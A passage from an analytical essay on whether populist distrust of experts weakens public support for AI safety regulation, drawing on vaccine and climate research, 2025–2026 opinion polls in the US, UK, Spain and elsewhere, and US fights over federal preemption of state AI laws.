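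Supporters of populist parties do not reject all experts either. Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2024), in *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters*, surveyed about 1,500 people in each of eight European countries in January 2022 and asked who should have more power over policy. Supporters of left-wing populist parties wanted a greater role for scientific experts, while supporters of right-wing ones were less enthusiastic. Both groups wanted a greater role for business leaders. People can therefore distrust politicians and still have considerable faith in scientists, business leaders or both. An American voter who wants Washington out of AI might be content to leave it to executives such as Altman and Huang.

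### Vaccines and the pandemic

The best test on health compares vaccines that people argue about with vaccines they mostly ignore. Kohler and Koinig (2022), in *The Effect of Science-Related Populism on Vaccination Attitudes and Decisions*, recruited 870 people, nearly all from Germany and Austria, through an online work platform and asked which vaccinations they had received by June 2021. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of science-related populism was associated with 23 percent lower odds of vaccination against Covid-19 and 40 percent lower odds for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). For someone with an even chance of being vaccinated, one extra point would lower that chance to about 44 percent for Covid-19 and 38 percent for MMR.

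Kohler and Koinig found no significant effect for vaccines against flu, tick-borne encephalitis, human papillomavirus and meningococcal disease, though the meningococcal result was borderline. They had chosen Covid-19 and MMR because the news covered both heavily. So general distrust of scientists seems to matter most when a public argument reminds people of it. Flu vaccines come from the same doctors and the same kind of research, but few people connect getting one with their opinion of elites.

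The MMR result also shows that a survey like this is weak evidence about causes. Most people receive that vaccine as small children, on their parents' decision, so an adult's opinion of scientists can hardly have caused it. Parents who distrust scientists may both skip the vaccine and raise children who share their distrust. The Covid-19 result has a different problem, since the vaccination campaigns were still under way and some of the unvaccinated were waiting their turn.

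The pandemic did not at first cause a general revolt against science. A panel survey that Mede and Schäfer published in 2022 found that science-related populism in Switzerland declined after the outbreak. Kohler and Koinig cite two large surveys in which trust in science rose in Germany and Switzerland during the pandemic. People there were living under unusually heavy restrictions that experts had recommended, so restrictions alone were evidently not enough to turn them against experts.

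Pearson (2026) reports in *The surprising truth about trust in science* that the share of Americans with confidence in scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87 percent in 2020 to 73 percent in 2023. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, it fell from 85 percent in 2020 to 65 percent in 2025, while among Democrats it barely moved, from 91 to 90 percent. Confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell over those years, so some of the decline had little to do with science.

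The political scientist James Druckman, whom Pearson interviewed, thinks changes in who belongs to each party explain part of the gap. Religious people, who have long trusted science less, moved towards the Republicans, and university graduates moved towards the Democrats. But switching parties does not change the national total, which fell by 14 points, so many Americans must have changed their minds about scientists.

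### When experts say something is safe

The experiment most relevant to distrust of a source was by the political scientist Eric Merkley. He surveyed about 3,600 Americans online and told a randomly chosen group what experts agree on about climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. People with a strong general mistrust of experts became more opposed to the experts' position after hearing what experts agreed on. Populist rhetoric strengthened the effect of their mistrust on their reaction, even when the rhetoric did not mention experts. Mede and Schäfer cite Merkley's 2020 work for a strong link between populism and mistrust of experts.

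This is better evidence of causation than the surveys, because people were randomly assigned to receive the message. Still, Merkley's volunteers came from an online work platform and were not a cross-section of the country, and opinions given minutes after reading a message may not last. The reaction also came from people who mistrust experts, so it is no reason to hide expert agreement from everyone else.

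Merkley's choice of topics matters for AI because distrust of experts can make regulation stricter or looser, depending on what the experts have said. People who reject experts' warnings about climate change want fewer rules, while people who reject their assurances that genetically modified food is safe would presumably want more. According to *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, people in ten European countries generally trusted science, but their trust in the safety of genetically modified food was among the lowest of any item.

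Among AI experts, Hubinger warns that AI could kill everyone, while Sacks and Huang tell audiences not to worry. A voter who distrusts all of them could reject the warning and oppose a testing law, or reject the reassurance and demand one. The resistance hypothesis therefore holds only if voters see the people who warn as the elite and the people who reassure as outsiders. Trump's allies have worked hard to present the dispute that way, though Huang runs one of the world's most valuable companies.

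### Distrust, cost and party cues

People may oppose a rule because they distrust whoever recommended it, because it costs them something, or because leaders they follow have told them to oppose it. Writers on the revolt against experts often treat these reasons as one. A driver who curses a fuel tax could have any of them, and each has a different remedy. Distrust calls for more credible messengers, cost calls for a refund or exemption, and opposition learned from leaders calls for support from politicians they follow.

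Merkley's experiment best isolates the effect of distrusting the source, because some people found the same position less attractive once they knew that experts held it. The Dutch survey is consistent with this effect. The Swiss evidence suggests that the fully hostile group is small. Cologna and colleagues warn that small groups can still matter, and cite research in which a committed 10 percent was enough to change the majority's view. That result depends on everyone else being undecided or quiet, which is rarely true of a contested law.

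**Burden on ordinary people.** Pandemic restrictions closed schools and stopped people from working, and drivers pay a fuel tax every time they fill the tank. People can accept the science and still think the burden is too great. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication whom Pearson quotes, argues that people often object to the policies that follow from science and not to the science itself. Someone who opposes regulation on principle has a reason to resent research that makes regulation look necessary. Surveys may then record distrust of scientists that began as dislike of a policy.

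A clean test would be to ask the same people about cheap and expensive rules that the same experts recommend. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes a survey questionnaire that makes a rough version possible. Respondents said whether they supported higher taxes on fossil fuels and on carbon-intensive foods, more public transport, more renewable energy and the protection of forests. If distrust of scientists drives opposition, distrustful people should dislike all five measures, whereas if cost drives it, trusting people should dislike the taxes too.

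Cologna and colleagues found no clear relationship between political orientation and trust in scientists in most countries. People on the right trusted scientists less in several European and North American countries but more in some countries in eastern Europe, southeast Asia and Africa. Cologna and colleagues suggest that the attitudes of political leaders explain this variation better than voters' own orientation. In the United States, according to Pearson's interviewees, some politicians realised in the mid-1990s that they could mobilise people who resented higher education, partly because of its cost. Leaders also follow their voters, however, so some of their apparent influence may be politicians repeating what their supporters already think.

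The three effects also reinforce one another. A burdensome rule gives politicians a reason to attack it, their attacks lead voters to distrust the experts, and that distrust makes the next rule harder to pass. Something like this seems to have happened with Covid-19 vaccination in the United States. The vaccine was free and took only a few minutes to get, but by the time it arrived people had lived through months of restrictions and arguments about them.

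### What AI safety rules have in common with fuel taxes and lockdowns

| | Fuel tax | Pandemic restrictions | AI testing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom opponents distrust | Climate scientists and politicians | Public health officials | Safety researchers, evaluators and AI companies |
| Cost to ordinary people | Small, frequent and visible | Large and immediate | Little directly, perhaps slower progress |
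| Cues from party leaders | Divided by party in many countries | Increasingly divided by party in the US | Trump against, Hawley and Bannon for |

AI testing laws differ most clearly from climate and pandemic policy in how much they would burden the public. A fuel tax of 25 cents a gallon costs a driver who buys 500 gallons a year $125. If a testing law cost each of six AI companies $10 million a year, and the companies passed all of it on to the public, each American adult would pay less than 25 cents a year. The law also wouldn't require anyone to stay at home, wear a mask or get vaccinated. If people opposed climate policy and pandemic restrictions mostly because of the burden, AI testing should meet much less opposition.

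Distrust of experts carries over to AI safety, but less directly, because safety advocates mostly want rules for companies, not for the public. A voter who thinks the advocates are strange and the companies are greedy could still support inspecting the companies. Distrust would do more damage once inspectors reported their results, because most people cannot check a test of a model's ability to design a bioweapon.

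Party cues are the most worrying similarity. Trump's September post invited his supporters to treat AI risk as they treat climate change. But most Republican leaders had given the same message on climate policy for years before the issue became so divisive, whereas on AI Republicans hear Trump on one side and Hawley, Bannon and the Humans First letter on the other. Kohler and Koinig's results suggest that distrust matters more when an issue becomes a public fight. A technical law that few people have heard of may, like a flu jab, provoke less resistance than one its supporters advertise as a stand against the president.

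Opponents of safety rules can also make the harm from those rules visible by describing slower AI as lost cures or lost jobs. Suppose an AI-designed drug would save 20,000 lives a year and a waiting period delayed it by three months. About 5,000 people who might have lived would die, far more than most regulations could be blamed for. A politician could bring a patient with the disease on stage, and safety advocates would have no comparable person to present.

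That argument is strongest against a general slowdown or a ban on superintelligence, and much weaker against testing. A drug must still go through years of clinical trials, so waiting a few months for a new model would often make little difference to when patients get the drug. Researchers could also keep using existing models. And the same politicians would have to persuade people that a rule that slows AI will lose them jobs, when many of those people fear that AI will take their jobs.

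Some safety rules would burden the public directly and visibly. A law that required people to prove their identity before using a powerful model, or barred them from downloading open models to run at home, would affect millions of users. It would resemble a pandemic rule much more than an inspection of Anthropic does. Supporters of safety governance who want to avoid the fate of climate policy have good reason to put the burden on a few companies first, and to delay rules on users until there is evidence that they are necessary.

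In Elephant in the Lab's *Populism, Science and Public Discourse* (2023), Mede said that science communication in the pandemic relied heavily on a top-down approach, and that some scientists ignored the risk of a backlash. He mentioned AI as a possible next case. Mede considers one demand of science-related populism, a say in experts' decisions, partly legitimate. He suggests that scientists hold real discussions with the public and open up advisory work now done in private. For AI, that would mean publishing evaluators' findings and letting people outside the field help decide which risks are acceptable. These steps would not persuade the people in Merkley's experiment who became more hostile when they learned that experts agreed, but judging by the Swiss figures, most people are not that hostile to experts.

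## What surveys show about trust and support for AI rules

Evidence from climate policy and vaccines applies only indirectly to AI, because many of the rules people resisted there applied to them personally. Surveys about AI can test the two hypotheses more directly. The resistance hypothesis predicts that people who distrust AI's leaders and advocates will be the least willing to support rules, and the constraint hypothesis predicts the opposite.

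### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal could aim to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. Because the features were combined at random, if people consistently chose proposals with a particular feature more often, that feature must have caused the difference.

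People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms as rule makers and international rules to national ones, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as large. Safety proposals led in every country, although the lead in China was small enough to be due to chance. Americans clearly preferred safety, and they preferred governments to firms.

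The authorship feature comes close to testing the resistance hypothesis. If people discounted safety rules because companies wrote them, safety should have lost much of its lead when technology firms wrote the rules. The lead shrank by about 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. On average, people even preferred a safety rule from technology firms to an innovation rule from a government. This counts against the idea that a rule's origin in the industry is enough to make people reject it. But the experiment did not name the firms, and the fieldwork took place nine months before the attacks on Anthropic and effective altruism in September 2026.

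Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. Agreement rose with age, education, income, knowledge of AI and a sense that AI is risky. It did not vary significantly with trust in technology firms, a result neither hypothesis predicts.

People's preferences about who should write the rules give slight support to the constraint hypothesis. Those with little trust in technology companies more strongly preferred governments to write them than those with a lot of trust did, though even the trusting group slightly preferred governments. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

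Political ideology and trust in government made no difference to support for regulation either. The ideology measure averaged three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so the result shows that the economic left and right support AI regulation to a similar degree. The measure does not cover party loyalty or the cultural resentments that Hawley and Lasch described.

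Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. Safety's lead over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. In these seven countries, then, the elite respondents were more willing to trade some safety for innovation, contrary to the populist picture of professionals imposing their fear of AI on everyone else.

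The same comparison gives the populist view some support, however. The elite's preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points larger. Since the average preference for governments was only about 3 points, people with none of the three advantages probably had hardly any. They wanted protection but did not especially want officials to provide it. This comparison was also exploratory, and an "elite" that includes dentists and bank managers is very different from the staff of METR or Anthropic.

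Online panels attract few people with little schooling, the group in which populism is likely to be strongest. To compensate, some respondents in Britain, India and South Africa were counted more than 16 times. No American respondent was counted as much as twice, so the American results are more reliable. About 39 percent of all respondents failed an attention check, but the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left them out.

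### Distrusting the leaders and wanting the standards

The American polls of autumn 2026 asked about actual companies, at a time when AI was in the news almost every day. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults conducted from September 24 to 27. In that poll, 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, 45 percent had no trust in them at all, and only 3 percent had a lot. The poll also found that 86 percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent opposed it.

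As with guardrails, most Americans who distrust AI leaders also support the standards. Seventy-four percent distrusted the leaders and at most 14 percent did not support the standards, so at least 60 percent distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. That is at least 81 percent of those who distrust AI leaders. At most about one in eight of them opposed the standards outright.

The totals can't show, however, whether distrustful people are more or less supportive than everyone else. If all of the other 26 percent of Americans support the standards, then 81 percent of distrustful people do, so they are somewhat less supportive. If every distrustful person supports the standards, then only 46 percent of the others do, so distrustful people are much more supportive. Only a breakdown of support by trust could settle the question.

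The public's reasons also differ from those of many safety advocates. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A testing law would cover both dangers, since evaluators check whether a model can help someone build a weapon as well as whether it escapes control. Advocates who talk only about superintelligence leave out the part of the case that most people already accept.

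In the last week of September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. The Associated Press's own story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), adds that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

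Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom they interviewed, was frustrated that Trump would not regulate the companies. She wanted lawmakers to pass the law even though she thought everyone in Washington was "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves" and didn't expect the Democrats to do better.

### Republicans after the hoax post

If Trump's hoax post of September 14 turned his supporters against AI safety rules, surveys from the following weeks should show a drop in Republican support for those rules.

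| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who runs it | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16 | Not named on the results sheet | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80% | 73% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | A news agency and a university research organisation | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to October 5 | A news agency and a commercial pollster | Want stricter regulation | 80% | 61% |
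| Navigator | October 1–5 | A progressive polling project | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |

The earliest results come from *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet on a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The sheet lists no pollster or sponsor, so relying on it alone would be unwise, but the surveys from better-known organisations also found that most Republicans wanted limits on AI. The Reuters/Ipsos figures on regulation come from International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

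Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the same figure for Republicans as Reuters and Ipsos. A sceptic might suspect that Navigator's questions favour regulation, because it helps progressives choose their messages, but Reuters and Ipsos have no such purpose. Only 12 percent of all Americans told Navigator that they wanted less regulation.

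Republicans did change their minds about AI itself. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) shows that their views moved from 47 percent favourable and 48 percent unfavourable in September to 54 and 39 percent in October. Among all Americans, the figures moved from 42 and 51 percent to 46 and 45 percent. Trump's campaign is an obvious possible cause, but Republicans had already been at 55 and 38 percent in December 2025, so the October figures could simply be a recovery from the frightening news of late summer.

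Most Americans who loved AI or used it often still wanted more regulation of it. In Navigator's polling, 57 percent of those who said they loved AI wanted more regulation, as did 62 percent of frequent users. Total support for more regulation was six points higher in October than in December.

No survey series asked Republicans the same question before and after September 14, so the available surveys can't rule out that Trump's post affected their support for rules. The party gap is already 13 points in Navigator's survey and 19 in the Reuters/Ipsos survey, and it could widen. But a majority of Republicans still disagreed with Trump three weeks after his post.

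Many Republicans had not followed Trump on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40 percent approved of how he handled AI, and 42 percent weren't sure. A third of Republicans told Reuters and Ipsos in October that his administration did not take AI's risks seriously enough, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. By November, 56 percent of registered voters disapproved of his handling of AI and 26 percent approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

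### Whom people trust to regulate

Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

| Body | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
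| None of those listed | 17% |

Americans picked independent experts over AI companies by more than two to one, so a general rejection of expertise is not the obstacle to testing laws. This fits the Swiss and international findings on trust in scientists. But the word "independent" explains some of the experts' lead, since few people would pick dependent experts. Slightly more than half of Americans also did not pick the experts, even though they had three choices.

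This makes the dispute over METR's independence more important than the other attacks on safety advocates. Complaints about shrimp or open borders are aimed at the advocates' characters, but the complaint that evaluators are too close to Anthropic is about their independence, the one quality for which the public says it would trust them. If people saw evaluators as an arm of the industry, trust in them might fall from 48 percent towards 21 percent.

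Trust in the political parties on AI is low and divided. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found a clearer Democratic lead, 42 to 29 percent, when registered voters were asked which party would do a better job. That question did not offer "neither", though 13 percent volunteered that there was no difference.

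Most Americans also don't know the people at the centre of the September quarrel. Navigator found that 83 percent were unfamiliar with Amodei, whom the White House and journalists saw as "the face of doomerism", and 65 percent were unfamiliar with Altman. Among those who knew them, more disliked than liked them, but only 12 percent of all Americans disliked Amodei.

Among the AI leaders people do know, Musk was unpopular overall, with 36 percent viewing him favourably and 56 percent unfavourably, but Republicans who liked him outnumbered those who didn't by 31 points. Zuckerberg was unpopular with both parties. When three quarters of Americans say they distrust AI leaders, many are presumably thinking of Musk and Zuckerberg, or of no one in particular. Few can be thinking of the effective altruists whom the Defense Department had in mind. So the fourth step of the argument for resistance,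 that the public sees safety rules as that elite's rules, has little support so far, because most people haven't heard of that elite's best-known member.

### "Billionaire tech power" in Britain

British researchers have directly studied what populist voters think of AI rules. *UK Compass* reports a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults by Diffusion and CPS Insights, with data from YouGov, and five focus groups. It also advises campaigners for regulation on strategy, so its interpretations come from people who want rules to pass.

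Eighty-five percent of British adults thought the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe, and 10 percent preferred voluntary guidelines from the industry. Eighty percent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65 percent wanted stronger laws and also distrusted that ability. People can therefore want rules while distrusting the government that would make them, just as they can while distrusting the companies.

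The researchers tested several ways of describing the issue. Only one, which presented regulation as reining in billionaire tech power, appealed to voters for both the Greens, on the left, and Reform UK, on the populist right. Even most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This fits the constraint hypothesis, since people who resent an elite support rules described as targeting that elite.

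A campaign against "billionaires" lets each side picture the ones it dislikes, but it might lose its appeal if it named a particular one. Musk had a favourable rating from 44 percent of Reform voters and 3 percent of Green voters, so a campaign against him would lose much of the populist right. The same is likely true of Republicans in the United States.

In the focus groups, people often described AI as something for the powerful. "It's for those people up there, it's not for us," said Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire. An NHS clinician thought the technology industry had written the Labour government's position on AI. Both remarks are close to the populist critique, and the second is an accusation of regulatory capture. But a policy researcher in one group rejected the conclusion Sacks draws from regulatory capture. She wanted to make the government capable of writing good rules, "not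 that we give up on rules because we've given up on government."

The British researchers also argue that worried voters move from Labour to the Greens if they think the state can still act, and to Reform if they think it can't. Their regional figures give this little support. In Scotland, 51 percent had no trust at all in the government's ability to control AI, and Reform gained 21 points, more than anywhere else. In the East Midlands, 64 percent had no trust, but Reform gained only 11 points.

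Their evidence on types of voter is better. The people they call Pragmatic Sceptics use AI a lot, worry about it and distrust the government, but believe the system can be repaired. Forty percent of them are switching to the Greens. Their Disengaged Traditionalists have mostly never tried AI, have lost faith in the establishment, and tend to switch to Reform. These groups differ in many other ways, and people also leave Labour over immigration or the cost of living.

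If the switch is real, distrustful voters would vote for politicians who promise to break up the system that has to enforce AI rules, rather than demand weaker rules. They might also dismiss an actual law as a show. The researchers therefore advise campaigners in distrustful areas to talk about making companies comply and giving people a way to complain when companies don't, instead of reassuring voters that AI will be regulated responsibly.

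### When trust in the rule-maker matters

The best evidence for the resistance hypothesis comes from continental Europe, where researchers asked about the institutions that write the rules. *Citizens’ Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) analyses an online survey of 1,269 Spanish adults from April 2025, funded by the Spanish State Research Agency. Respondents rated their support for regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.88, and nearly a third chose 10.

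In Spain, AI rules come mainly from the European Union, through its AI Act. People who trusted the European Parliament more, or thought the EU shared their values, were more supportive. Each extra point of trust, also on a scale from 0 to 10, went with 0.095 points more support, and each extra point of shared values with 0.148. Someone at the top of both scales would be about 2.4 points more supportive than someone at the bottom of both, other things being equal. That difference is enough to turn clear support into near neutrality for a Spaniard who thinks Brussels is a remote elite.

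Trust in Spain's parliament and satisfaction with its government made no significant difference, which suggests that support depends on trust in the particular body people associate with the rules. Support was also higher among people who would rather have experts than the government make decisions for the country. This preference is the opposite of science-related populism, which implies that people who reject expert rule are somewhat less supportive of AI regulation. The model explained only about 23 percent of the variation in support among Spaniards.

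In their Spanish survey, Miranda Olivares and colleagues found that left–right position had no effect on support for regulating AI, but a preference for state intervention over the free market was the strongest predictor in their model. Lundgren and Tallberg, whose ideology index also asked about the role of the state, found no such link. The Spanish index included support for climate laws and rent controls, and people who favor those rules may be more inclined to favor rules in general. The Spanish survey also asked only whether to regulate, without presenting any trade-offs.

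The Spanish team cites an earlier study with a similar result. In 2023 the political scientist Pascal König and colleagues found that people with little trust in government and parliament were more likely to want no AI regulation, or only soft, voluntary rules. The resistance hypothesis predicts this, but here the distrusted elite is politicians rather than AI companies or safety advocates.

König's later research in Germany, also cited by the Spanish team, examined attitudes to the use of AI in government. People strongly committed to pluralism and political opposition were less willing to let AI take over high-level political decisions, while those who saw politics as solving problems efficiently were more open to it. On Müller's definition, populists deny that their opponents are legitimate, so they may have fewer objections than liberals to replacing politicians with AI. If so, populists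 could be hostile to AI companies and still have some sympathy for rule by AI. However, König studied people's ideas of democracy, not their views on safety laws.

The European and American results can both be right. Distrust of companies doesn't seem to reduce support for rules, and may increase it, but distrust of the authority writing or enforcing them sometimes does reduce support, at least where people can name that authority. The United States does not yet have an AI safety rule-maker as well known as the EU. If a federal testing agency were created, opponents could attack it as they attack other agencies, and the Spanish pattern might then appear in the United States.

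### Earlier surveys

Majority support for controlling AI predates ChatGPT. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2019, more than four in five agreed that robots and AI should be carefully managed. Respondents had more confidence in university researchers and the military to develop AI than in technology companies. In 2023, most Americans in the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey supported regulation that would slow AI down.

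News agencies, universities and commercial pollsters now find as much support for AI regulation as these surveys did, or more. That answers an objection a critic like Sacks would raise, that these surveys came from organisations close to effective altruism. Zhang and Dafoe's report was published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extinction risks, and AIMS was run by the Sentience Institute, which studies the moral status of AI and animals.

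*UK Compass* cites a longer series of British surveys, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which support for AI regulation rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2024–25. This rise came before the public knew of Coxon, Mythos or the July break-ins, so a publicity campaign in one month of 2026 can't have caused it.

### What the polls cannot show

**People can support AI rules in a survey without giving anything up.** This is true of those who told Quinnipiac that standards should apply "even if it slows down AI development." Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is a better test because participants had to turn down innovation to choose safety, but the choice was still hypothetical. Warnings about lost cures could weaken that support. When Navigator asked people to choose the two things that gave them most hope about AI, 50 percent picked its possible impact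 on health and science, compared with 36 percent who picked the economy.

**Most people don't count AI among their top issues.** When Navigator asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 7 percent included AI in December 2025, 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. The share rose quickly but remained well below inflation at 61 percent, jobs and the economy at 44 and health care at 41. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about AI risk, said in October that AI was not most Americans' top issue and should not be. Quinnipiac found that 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but voters can have that preference and still base their vote on other issues, such as prices.

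Low public priority also allows the lopsided lobbying that Stigler described, so a testing bill could fail even if the resistance hypothesis is wrong about public opinion.

**The wording moves the numbers.** Within about ten days in September, three pollsters asked Americans about the speed of AI development in different ways.

| Pollster | What people could answer | Share wanting a slower pace |
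|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | A slowdown would be good, bad, or not sure | 55% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64% |
| Quinnipiac | Four options, including slowing down and stopping until safety can be evaluated | 77% |

The 22-point spread is larger than the party gap on most of these questions. It arises partly because a third of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Only 13 percent of all respondents thought a slowdown would be bad. Similarly, 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone took a side, compared with 52 percent in Navigator's poll.

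Words such as "guardrails" and "independent" also sound good to almost everyone, so 91 percent of Americans can think guardrails important without agreeing on any law. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent said safety should come before innovation and 69 percent thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). At least half of Americans hold both views, and the poll did not make them choose. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent thought developing AI safely was more important and 23 percent preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. But that question named no rival, and the result might be closer if it said "China".

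### The experiment that would decide the matter

Lundgren and Tallberg varied who writes the rules, not who campaigns for them. The American pollsters asked about standards and guardrails without naming anyone who wanted them. To test the resistance hypothesis properly, researchers would have to describe the same safety law to everyone and vary only who advocates for it.

Researchers could describe a law that requires independent testing of the most powerful models before release, and randomly assign each participant to read one of five versions. One version would name no advocate. The others would say the law was proposed by AI company executives, AI company employees, researchers who depend on effective altruist donors, or a panel of ordinary citizens chosen by lot. Before reading, participants would answer questions about their trust in AI leaders, trust in experts, party loyalty and populist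 attitudes. Afterwards, they would say whether they supported the law and who they thought would gain from it.

| | Resistance hypothesis | Constraint hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Naming executives or effective altruists | Lowers support | Changes little |
| People who distrust AI leaders | Show the largest drop | Support the law at least as much as others |
| Naming a citizens' panel | Brings support back | Changes little |

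The question about who gains would help explain any drop. If people turned against the executives' version because they thought the companies would profit, the capture argument would explain the drop, and exempting small firms or adding public inspectors might reverse it. If they turned against the effective altruists' version even though they thought the companies would lose from it, the cause would be dislike of the advocates, and only different advocates could reverse the drop.

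Most surveys are too small to answer this. If 80 percent support the law when it has no named advocate, researchers need about 1,000 people per version to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point drop. They need about 4,000 per version to detect that the drop is 5 points larger in the more distrustful half of the sample than in the other half. Five versions would then take around 20,000 people, more than Lundgren and Tallberg recruited in seven countries. Researchers with less money could test only three versions, with no advocate, company executives or a citizens' panel.

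Two additions would make the results more useful. The first is to randomly vary whether the law binds only the companies or also requires users to prove their identity. If distrust lowered support only when the law affected users, the comparison with lockdowns would apply to identity checks but not to testing. The second is to let people give part of their payment for taking the survey to a campaign for or against the law, which would show whether they would give up money for their position.

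High initial support would also distort the results. When 80 or 90 percent already support a law, support has little room to rise, so the experiment would detect resistance more easily than extra enthusiasm for binding a distrusted elite. Researchers could get around this by asking people to choose between a stricter and a milder version of the law instead of asking whether they support it.

Even a well-designed experiment would tell many of its subjects something new, since people who have never heard of Amodei cannot think less of a law because he supports it until a researcher mentions him. The results would therefore show how the public might react if critics got most people to associate safety rules with effective altruists and AI executives. Navigator's figures suggest that critics had not done so by October 2026.

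## Elections, legislation and the choice of allies

Surveys found large majorities in favour of AI safety rules, but Congress had not passed any by the end of November 2026. If voters' distrust of safety advocates explained this, candidates who backed the rules should have lost votes for doing so, or voters should have rejected rules that reached the ballot. There is little sign of either. Most of the resistance in 2025 and 2026 came from the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and donors with financial interests in AI. Some came from people who thought the proposed rules were too weak.

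### Federal attempts to override state laws

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws and the federal government has none, so a law that preempted state laws without replacing them would remove most existing safety rules. The House of Representatives approved something close to that in May 2025, when it passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

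Populist Republicans such as Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee voted with the majority, but so did Ted Cruz of Texas, who had written the Senate's version of the ban. The vote is therefore weak evidence of who really opposed the ban, and the senators' earlier conduct is more informative. Hawley had fought the ban, while Blackburn had negotiated a shorter one with Cruz and then abandoned it. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had voted for the budget bill, but later said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would have voted no.

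Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order telling Sacks and the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. Andreessen Horowitz soon published nine policy proposals of its own (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Blackburn also released a bill, whose full title promises to eliminate "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She evidently objected only to removing state laws without replacing them, not to having a national rulebook.

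An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or federal agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Some state Republicans also objected, including Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who disagreed with the White House and argued that states must keep the power to pass AI laws (Transformer, *AI populism's safety problem*).

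The next attempt included safety rules. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and it also angered unions and consumer advocates, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

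This is the clearest case of distrust holding up a safety measure, and the people who held it up wanted stricter rules. Anthropic's leaked draft met the same objection in October. An awkward consequence of the constraint hypothesis is that people who want to bind the companies may refuse any bargain the companies could accept, and for now the result is no federal law.

### What Republican voters made of it

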